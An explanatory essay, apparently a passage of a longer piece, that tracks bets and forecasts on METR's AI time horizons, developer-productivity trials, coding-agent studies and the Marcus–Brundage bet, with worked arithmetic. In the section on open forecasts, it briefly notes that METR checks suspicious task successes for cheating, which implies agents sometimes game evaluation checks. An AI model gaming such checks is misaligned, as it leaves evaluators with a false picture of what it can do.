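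tdko's thread has an example of how misleading a single result can be. When Opus 4.6 came out at nearly three times the horizon of Opus 4.5, METR also reported that GPT-5.3 had a shorter horizon than GPT-5.2. tdko thought the pair of results was probably just noise. Only the high one mattered to the bet.

A plateau takes much longer to establish. If the best models had stayed at 5 hours, one more disappointing release would have been weak evidence, since companies don't release a record-breaking model every month. METR says its error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, so a 5-hour estimate has a range of 2.5 to 10 hours. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it should reach 20 hours after 14 months, with a range of 10 to 40. The two ranges would overlap until then. Even after 14 months, an apparent plateau could be due to a shortage of good long tasks rather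 than a limit on AI.

The deadline spared Kokotajlo that wait, but it also meant that Wyeth could have won without being right. If the best horizon at the end of 2026 had been 6 hours, Wyeth would have won even though the horizon had grown sixfold in under two years. Growth would have slowed but not stopped, with the horizon doubling about every eight and a half months instead of every seven.

He could also have lost the bet even if he was right that growth would stall. He reportedly expected a range of 4 to 16 hours, so a stall at 12 hours would have fit his prediction but still passed the line he bet on. When he conceded, one model had passed 8 hours. A single new high can't show whether growth will continue, but it did show that his line was too low and that he was wrong to think METR's tasks would show by then that the recent progress was an illusion.

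The sceptic who had expected models to pass 8 hours by reusing templates had no such reason to reconsider, because that view and Kokotajlo's predicted the same result from METR. To tell the two views apart, Kokotajlo and the sceptic would have needed to bet on whether the same models could take over a software engineer's ordinary day of work, with its unclear requests and unfamiliar code.

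## Forecasts for 2026 that were overtaken within months

Some people who expected METR's time horizons to keep growing also underestimated how fast they would grow. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, the METR researcher who had come third in AI Digest's survey for 2025, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year. By 5 March she thought that forecast was too low.

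### How Cotra arrived at 24 hours

In January, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record time horizon, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Cotra explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the record would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently. She saw a 60% chance that the record would end the year between about 15 hours, her 20th percentile, and about 40, her 80th.

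Opus 4.5 came out about 13 months before the deadline, so we can calculate how fast horizons had to grow for each of her figures to come true.

| Longest horizon at the end of 2026 | Doublings from 4.8 hours | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 15 hours (20th percentile) | 1.6 | 7.9 months |
| 24 hours (median) | 2.3 | 5.6 months |
| 40 hours (80th percentile) | 3.1 | 4.3 months |

Her median forecast included only a slight acceleration. On METR's first task suite, the doubling time since 2024 was about 3.6 months. At that pace, the record would have reached about 60 hours after thirteen months, well above her 80th percentile.

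Cotra's 80th-percentile forecast was a time horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, and 40 hours was her guess at the real value. She noted that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately.

### The retraction

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. For Cotra's median forecast to be right, the record could double only once more in the roughly eleven months that remained.

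METR's 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which covered all three of Cotra's figures, so the estimate alone could hardly show which part of her range was right. She didn't take it literally and looked at individual tasks instead. METR's suite had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated human time of more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Outside the suite, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns C code into machine instructions), which would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, and the specifications were unusually precise, but Cotra thought that agents already had a horizon of more than 100 hours on tasks like these.

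For METR's own tasks, which are less precisely specified, she now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, or roughly one every three and a half months. In effect, she had switched from extrapolating the long-run trend to extrapolating the recent one.

Cotra also wondered whether the concept of a time horizon would break down for tasks that take several weeks. Five people can't usefully share the work of fixing one failing test, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years has to be divided. She compared long projects to a school maths test with 100 questions, which amounts to 100 separate tasks of 30 seconds each. If most long projects are like that, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and the measured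 horizon would rise sharply without the agents improving to match. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. A colleague suggested that the calendar time a large team would need would be a better measure of difficulty.

In August, Cotra graded ten other predictions from the same day in January, with a lot of help from two AI models. She had given about an 80% chance that AI would do each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about 20% for each of five harder ones. AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It had probably also made a passable visual novel. Among the harder tasks, she thought AI had achieved a publishable mathematics paper "in spirit", because agents had settled more than a dozen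 open questions but might not be able to write up their results well enough. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. She judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted.

### METR's staff and an outside panel

Cotra's colleagues had made similar forecasts. In late 2025, before METR had measured Opus 4.5, an employee asked the staff how long the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026. A trader quoted the results under Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* (2025). On average, respondents gave a 68% chance that it would exceed 16 hours and a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and about half were technical researchers.

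If the probability between 16 and 32 hours is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the staff's median forecast was about 22 hours. The record at the time was under three hours, so they expected about three doublings in 13 months. That is faster than Cotra's median required, and one reader asked whether it wasn't "way above-trend". The staff's answers also assumed that METR would still be publishing a comparable number, which they thought only about 60% likely because METR had too few tasks longer than 8 hours.

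Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of the 80% horizon from a much larger group, its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), alongside members of the public. The survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. When the survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

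On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was six minutes above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts'. The experts had expected the horizon to slightly more than double in eight months, close to METR's earlier trend of doubling every seven months, and most of that growth had happened before the survey closed.

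The experts' longer forecast was even more cautious, with the median expert giving even odds that an AI would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, which would take until September 2027 if the horizon doubled every seven months. The experts were therefore forecasting a considerable slowdown, whereas the superforecasters' median date for reaching 8 hours was 2028.

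### Running out of tasks

On the day METR published the Mythos estimate, it added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its task suite could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Cotra's median and the 32-hour threshold in the staff poll were both above that limit. With more than seven months left in 2026, both forecasts were about a range in which METR couldn't tell one model from another.

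Once a model solves most of the longest tasks, METR has to extend the fitted curve past them. Suppose the 20 longest tasks each take a person 12 hours, and a model's odds of success halve each time the length doubles. A model that solves 15 of the 20 has odds of 3 to 1, so its horizon, the task length at which its odds are even, is 12 × 3 = 36 hours. Solving 16 would make the horizon 48 hours, and solving 19 would make it 228 hours. Whether the forecast was too low or much too high would therefore depend on a handful of tasks, and for some of these the time a person needs is a guess.

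METR had anticipated this, and wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that it would have to build longer tasks. In the meantime, METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 on its results page as recent models without a time horizon, and advised readers not to treat its published figures as a full list of the most capable models.

### METR's November update

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models could finish was doubling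 roughly every 3.6 months.

If a working week is 40 hours, the record had passed Cotra's January median and reached roughly her 80th percentile with six weeks to go. A result that high should happen about one time in five, so it isn't strong evidence that her range was too narrow. Her error in the pace was also moderate. Her median implied a doubling every 5.6 months. A doubling every 3.6 months is a little over 50% faster, which is not much worse than the 30–50% she found for her other milestones. The error looks larger in hours because it compounded over a year.

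The simplest forecast, which extended the trend since 2024 from Opus 4.5, did best. It would have given just under 50 hours by 20 November. Cotra's revised guess of over 100 hours may turn out too high, since going from 40 hours to 100 takes almost five months at 3.6 months per doubling. If the record ends the year below 49 hours, the midpoint between 24 and 100 on a logarithmic scale, her January median of 24 hours will have been closer than her revised guess.

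All this depends on the 40-hour figure, and most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people shifted horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 40-hour figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, because an error that affects every model equally doesn't alter the slope of the trend. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might alter the slope, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that bias.

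Doublings of the time horizon may also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the growth before 2025 was therefore less impressive than it looked. This objection applies much less to the forecasts for 2026, which started from a horizon of almost five hours.

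### Work that needs judgment

Models did less well on the new open-ended tasks. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, whereas models had been "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a doubling time, so forecasters can't extrapolate a trend in judgment as Cotra did for software. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish.

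Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported a related gap between its models' performance on tasks from its employees and their better performance on METR's original suite. The author and investor Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind to estimate the size of the gap. Faisal reports Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon on real work as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times higher, or roughly 11 hours and 5 hours. If those extrapolations are roughly right, AI passed the expert panel's 3.4 hours well before the deadline, and perhaps also the 8 hours that the median expert had expected by 2030. Naam's estimates for real work were far below both thresholds.

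### How the markets provide for a changed test

People who bet on METR's time horizon had to decide in advance how to settle the bet if METR changed its tasks or stopped publishing. Two Manifold markets had different rules for this.

Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* will switch to a new METR task suite if METR releases one that clearly replaces the old suite and has comparable difficulty at the same task length. Eli Lifland, one of the organisers of AI Digest's survey, has the final say. The answer comes from a best-fit line through the models that set a record in the 12 months up to the latest record, so one lucky measurement matters less than it would in a bet on the highest value.

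The condition about difficulty matters because a change in the tasks can distort the measured doubling time. Suppose the old suite gives the best model a horizon of 12 hours, and nine months later a new suite gives a newer model a horizon of 48 hours. The horizon appears to have doubled twice, or once every 4.5 months. But if the new tasks make every horizon look 1.5 times as long as the old tasks would, the real growth is from 12 to 32 hours, and the doubling time is 6.4 months. Retesting the old models on the new tasks would remove most of this error. Lifland still has to decide whether METR's longer, more open-ended tasks count as a clear successor.

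A trader asked what would happen if METR stopped publishing measurements. Another calculated that if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, the market would have settled on 3.7 months, based on the seven record-setting models of the preceding year. Nearly all of that year was in 2025, so the market would have paid out on that year's growth even though it was meant to be about 2026.

By March 2026, traders on this market gave a 70% chance to a doubling time of less than 4.5 months. They gave only a 15% chance to 5.5 months or more, the range that includes the pace behind Cotra's January median, and a 17% chance to between 3.5 and 4 months, the range that includes METR's November figure.

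The market on the best horizon by August 2026 used whatever headline result METR published for models released by 31 August, and allowed until 31 October for measurements to arrive. That deadline fell about three weeks before METR's new results, so traders who held "16 to 24 hours" or "24 hours or more" depended on an old task suite that METR considered unreliable in that range. If METR stopped publishing a headline figure and switched to very different tasks, the market could resolve N/A, which on Manifold cancels the bets.

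Cancelling a market is unfair to people who expect fast progress, because fast progress makes a suite useless. Suppose a trader sees a 40% chance of a horizon of at least 24 hours, and expects the market to be cancelled in half of those cases and none of the others. Out of 100 such futures, 20 pay out, 60 lose and 20 return the stake, so the contract is worth only 20 / 80 = 25% to a trader who believes the chance is 40%. The contract on 24 hours or more traded at 4% in December 2025, and that low price may have partly reflected doubts about METR's tasks rather than about AI.

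### What is still open

Most of these forecasts formally run until 31 December 2026, and Cotra specified 11:59 p.m. Pacific time. Several of them concern the longest time horizon measured so far, which can fall only if METR corrects it, so some are already effectively settled.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Forecast value | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest 50% horizon (Cotra) | Median of 24 hours | About a working week |
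| Longest 50% horizon over 32 hours (METR staff) | 29% | About a working week |
| Longest 80% horizon (expert panel) | Median of 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May, probably more by November |
| Epoch Capabilities Index (Cotra) | Median of 169 | 166 |
| Doubling time in 2026 (Manifold) | 70% for under 4.5 months | About 3.6 months |

Cotra's forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, has held up much better than her forecast for the horizon. She started from January's record of 154 and added about a year's growth at the recent annual rate of 15.5 points. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra has since reached 166. On the index's software engineering benchmarks, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164. Cotra relied on the recent rate for the index but mostly on the long-run rate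 for the horizon, which probably explains much of the difference in accuracy.

Two of her other forecasts also remain open. She expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. She also gave a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated, meaning that the leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and lose less than a quarter of its speed. In November, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that AI had probably already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. A doubling alone doesn't show near-full automation, because a company could progress twice as fast with AI and still make almost no progress without its researchers.

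The doubling-time market is the hardest to predict, because a new record in December would change the fitted line. METR usually needs at least one or two weeks to measure a model, since it runs each task six times and people then check suspicious successes for cheating. Lifland may count a model released in 2026 even if METR measures it later, so traders might not know the result until well into January.

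## Forecasts of how much AI speeds up programmers

Cotra and her colleagues forecast what AI agents could do on their own. An employer may care more about how much time agents save its programmers, which a time horizon doesn't measure. In 2025, METR asked people to forecast the time saved, then tested their forecasts in an experiment. Economists, machine-learning experts and the programmers who took part all expected AI to make the work faster, but the programmers took 19% longer when they could use it.

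### The 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with 16 open-source developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug fixes and features for their own project. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They timed their own work, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

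Listing the tasks before the coin toss avoids a problem with earlier field studies, which counted lines of code, commits or pull requests and found gains of 14–51%. Those counts can go up without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code and developers may split their work into smaller pieces.

METR gave the outside experts an incentive to be accurate, though nobody bet against anyone else. It also gave them detailed information about the study's design, the projects and the developers' experience with AI.

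| | Change in time with AI | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. If this is the usual 95% interval, the result is about two standard errors from no effect and almost six from the developers' forecast. The trial is strong evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic, but much weaker evidence that AI slowed these developers down.

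### A slowdown that the developers didn't notice

After the trial, the developers still thought AI had cut their time by 20%. They had done each task only once, either with or without AI, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Quentin Anthony, one of the 16, suggested another reason in a post quoted in IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* He compared AI to a button with a 1% chance of fixing everything, and said it is more enjoyable to keep pressing the button than to do the hard work.

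People's impressions of their own speed are therefore a poor way to settle a bet. O'Reilly reports that 132 Anthropic engineers surveyed in late 2025 put their productivity gain at 50%. The developers in the trial thought they took 0.80 times as long with AI but actually took 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. An error of that size would account for the whole gain reported at Anthropic. The engineers there may well have judged better, but we can't tell from the survey. Self-assessment is less of a problem for a market like Grugett's, because it is easier to tell whether an agent has finished a feature than whether it has saved an hour.

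### What a sceptic can conclude from the trial

The trial is evidence that the AI tools of early 2025 didn't help experts working on code they knew well, however well AI does on benchmarks. It doesn't support a sceptic's broader conclusion that AI doesn't help programmers in general. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much the choice of programmers, code and tools matters.

Suppose that instructing an agent and checking its work takes 30 minutes, and that the agent succeeds half the time. When it fails, the developer does the task by hand. If the task takes *t* minutes by hand, the average time with AI is

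30 + 0.5 × *t*.

A newcomer to the project who would need two hours to do a task by hand takes 90 minutes on average with the agent, which is 25% less. With the same agent, someone who knows the code and could do the task by hand in 30 minutes takes 45, which is 50% longer.

The developers in the trial were more like the second person. Their projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for changes, and they already knew both the code and the standards. Becker and colleagues note that earlier studies of generative AI tended to find larger gains for less experienced workers.

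A better model can also turn a slowdown into a speedup. A task that takes an hour by hand takes 66 minutes (10% longer) with an agent that succeeds 40% of the time, but 48 minutes (20% less) with one that succeeds 70% of the time. One person quoted by IBM considered Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, released after the models most of the developers used, "significantly better". Practice may also matter, since only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before.

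The result also depended on the developers' judgement about when to use AI. They could work by hand even when the coin toss allowed AI, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown if they had known which tasks would take longer with it.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five and against six, and the other ten remained unclear. Many of the likely causes were specific to the setting, and they warned against concluding that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models wouldn't help the same developers.

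These limits don't excuse the experts' forecasts, because the experts knew about the setting when they made them. The sceptic was right that people overestimated AI's usefulness in early 2025, but the trial gives little reason to expect the same result a year later.

### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 to find out whether the result had changed (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). It had the same basic design, with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks.

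This time, the ten returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so people who had bet on whether METR's next trial would show a speed-up could have disagreed about who won.

There is somewhat better evidence that AI's effect on developers' speed improved between the two trials. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is about 2.3 standard errors, if the trials' errors were independent. However, the first figure includes six developers who were not in the second trial, and AI may have affected their speed differently.

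METR considered the new data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some declined to take part. Of those who took part, 30–50% said they had left out some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three, which is 27.5% overall. If the developer submits only the first seven, METR measures a saving of 5%.

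For this reason, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reaches about 20% with assumptions deliberately chosen to favour large speed-ups. Other problems could bias the result in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, which made their time hard to record, and some wrote more tests or documentation in one condition than in the other.

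Turning down paid work is better evidence of someone's beliefs than a survey answer because money is at stake, which is also why Tabarrok prefers bets to talk. But METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so refusing meant giving up less money. People may also refuse because working without AI is unpleasant, even if it isn't much slower. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

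### Two models on one task

One way to avoid the problem is to let everyone use AI but vary the model. METR tried this in a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a newer model. They had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model further training) run faster.

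People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI or choose which tasks to submit, so the pilot mostly avoids the earlier experiment's selection problem. But it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people with no AI, and it covers only one task, with a goal that a computer can measure.

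A speed-up of this kind can also come from a small difference in results. In an invented example, people with the older model cut a script's running time from 100 minutes to 52 in 4.4 hours, and to 50 in eight hours. A newer model that gets them to 50 minutes in 4.4 hours is 1.8 times as fast by METR's measure, although the script they have after 4.4 hours is only two minutes faster than the one they had with the older model.

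### More code, but not more finished software

A company doesn't necessarily produce more software when its programmers write code faster. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied this with data from Jellyfish, a company that tracks software teams' work. They compared the output of 718 firms before and after they introduced coding agents, according to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026).

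Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) quotes the main findings from an Ars Technica report. After firms introduced agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the rate at which firms completed work items in tracking systems such as Jira did not change significantly, and the items had not become larger or more complex. Chen and Stratton also could not attribute any significant change in employment to AI.

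Much of the extra code had to wait for review. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%, and the share that reviewers sent back for changes nearly doubled. With 23% more pull requests each taking 49% longer, about 83% more would be open at once (1.23 × 1.49 = 1.83). By March 2026, 80% of the firms used some AI review, but AI wrote only 23% of the review comments. One junior engineer quoted by Pipeline Mag had to wait for a senior colleague who could review the work about once a week.

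The firms weren't randomly assigned to use agents, so other changes could explain part of the result. Pipeline Mag mentions one such change, stricter approval rules after outages. The lack of a significant change also doesn't rule out a modest increase in finished work.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to compare those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. It found that commits rose by a total of 180% with autonomous coding agents. MIT Sloan reports that releases, the versions of a program that developers make available to users, rose by only 30%.

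Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which AI can do little to replace the human part of the work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that AI can't replace human effort at all. In the standard economic formula with that elasticity, and with equal weight on both parts, output is

*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the part done by AI and *H* is the human part. Both start at 1. If *A* rises to 2.8, an increase of 180%, *Y* rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26% until people did more of their part. The equal weights are an assumption, but the example shows how a large gain in coding can turn into a small gain in releases.

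People may not want the extra software either. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps in four marketplaces, but no rise in total app use.

### Why a capability bet and a usefulness bet can disagree

Suppose that at the start of 2025 Ana had bet Ben that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would pass 75% by the end of the year, and, separately, that METR would find in its trial that AI saved experienced developers time. She would have won the first bet, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%, but lost the second. The first bet was about capability, meaning which tasks a model can complete, while the second was about how much the model helps people, which also depends on how fast they work without it, how long they spend checking its output and what else slows them down.

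Some of the difference would have come from timing. The developers in the trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.5, which came out in November, had a time horizon about five times as long as 3.7 Sonnet's by METR's measure. Usefulness studies will often lag like this, because people have to adopt a tool before researchers can collect data on it. The newest model at the deadline can settle a capability bet, but a usefulness bet may depend on models that are six months old or more.

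But newer models don't automatically close the gap. In June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most developers who had used it in Claude Code went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, reports that Yining Hua of Harvard found almost no change in how much of these developers' work was merged. Adopting an agent had made much more difference than which model it used. This is compatible with METR's 1.8-fold speed-up, which was measured on a single task that needed no review and against the older Opus 4.6.

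Models that top a benchmark ranking can still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week assessment in which METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The estimate also covers mostly well-defined tasks. Ben could therefore accept that AI was helping Anthropic raise its models' scores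 quickly and still bet that an ordinary software company would ship little more than before.

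## Longer bets that include a coding task

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, made a three-year bet on ten tasks, only one of which is writing software. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027.

### $20,000 against $2,000

Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027* sets out a bet in which the loser donates to a charity the winner chooses. Brundage would give $20,000 and Marcus would give $2,000, so Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000 / 22,000, or about 91%.

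Both men also promised to donate their stakes if they win, to a charity of their own choice, so the winner effectively decides where all $22,000 goes. This lowers the confidence that Brundage needs, unless he thinks money for Marcus's charity is wasted. Suppose he thinks it does half as much good there as at his own. Compared with simply giving $20,000 to his own charity, he breaks even when

22,000 × *p* + 11,000 × (1 − *p*) = 20,000,

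which makes *p* about 82%.

The odds show much less about Marcus's beliefs, because he only has to think Brundage's chance of winning is below 91% to expect a profit. The two later added a note asking readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. Shortly after the bet began, 54 forecasters gave Brundage a 17% chance on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. If they were right, Brundage would lose about $16,000 on average.

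Marcus and Brundage must agree on a panel of judges, who will decide the bet and may take months to do so. A task counts if AI could have done it by the deadline at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody actually had AI do it. Marcus and Brundage didn't want a task to fail just because nobody had a commercial reason to try it. The judges may therefore have to estimate what AI could have done. They may also have to decide whether the systems were general enough, since ten separate systems built for ten tasks wouldn't count.

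### 10,000 lines without a bug

Marcus wrote the coding task two and a half years earlier, for a proposed bet with Elon Musk. In 2022 Musk tweeted that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks, which Marcus had compiled with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) reported that other people added money until the pool reached $500,000, but Musk didn't reply. *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) reported that Metaculus forecasters thought Musk would probably win.

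The coding task is the same in both lists. An AI must "reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines" from a description in ordinary language or from conversations with a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries (collections of ready-made code) doesn't count.

"Reliably" has no number attached, unlike Grugett's 90%. "Bug-free" is stricter than it may sound. If an AI's bugs occur at random, averaging one per 10,000 lines, a 10,000-line program has only a 37% chance of containing none. To write bug-free programs of that length nine times out of ten, the AI would have to average about one bug per 95,000 lines. The judges also couldn't easily confirm a success, since a program can pass every test and still have bugs.

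The rule about libraries is also vague. Programmers rarely write everything themselves, and someone building a website will normally use other people's code for the database, the login page and much else. A strict judge could call that gluing, while a lenient one might object only to a program that does almost nothing of its own.

*In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, a Manifold market based on the task, ran into these problems. Its creator considered "bug-free" silly and untestable, and will instead accept an AI program with no more bugs than a human's version. If one version has many small bugs and the other has a few serious ones, the creator will decide which is better. The AI may use libraries about as often as human programmers do. It needs to manage only typical projects that a median programmer at a large technology company could complete, not highly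 secure code or an efficient optimising compiler.

These changes could easily reverse the answer. If a person's program has ten bugs and the AI's has eight, the AI meets Manifold's standard but fails Marcus's original wording. In July 2025, traders gave the easier version an 80% chance of being met by the end of 2029. That price isn't a forecast for the bet with Brundage, which has a harder standard and ends two years sooner.

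### A compiler and a copied toolkit

The length of the program in Marcus's coding task is no longer the difficulty. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a C compiler in February 2026. After two weeks and almost 2,000 sessions, they had produced 100,000 lines of code, ten times what the task requires. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system's core and passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites. It used no libraries except the standard one for the programming language Rust, so it should satisfy even a strict reading of the rule about gluing. The project cost just under $20,000, or 2% of the computing budget that Marcus and Brundage allow for a task.

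But Carlini lists several bugs and other shortcomings in the compiler. The agents' own assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. The compiler relied on GCC, an existing compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features and repairs often broke something that had worked before. Carlini tried hard to fix some of these problems but only partly succeeded. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the programmer Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code and considered it a competent textbook implementation.

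Carlini was also a highly expert user. He put most of his effort into the agents' tests and working environment, and didn't supervise them line by line. When all 16 got stuck on the same bug, he wrote a test program that compiled most of Linux with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug.

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with METR, tests something closer to "bug-free". An AI has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read the documentation and look at some example tests, but it has no internet access or third-party libraries. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests and counts a task as solved only if the new program's output matches the original's on every test.

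One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did it in 14 hours for $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an unusual case in a rarely used command for editing dates. Epoch AI calls this near-perfect, but it isn't a full solution under Epoch AI's own rule, and it isn't literally bug-free.

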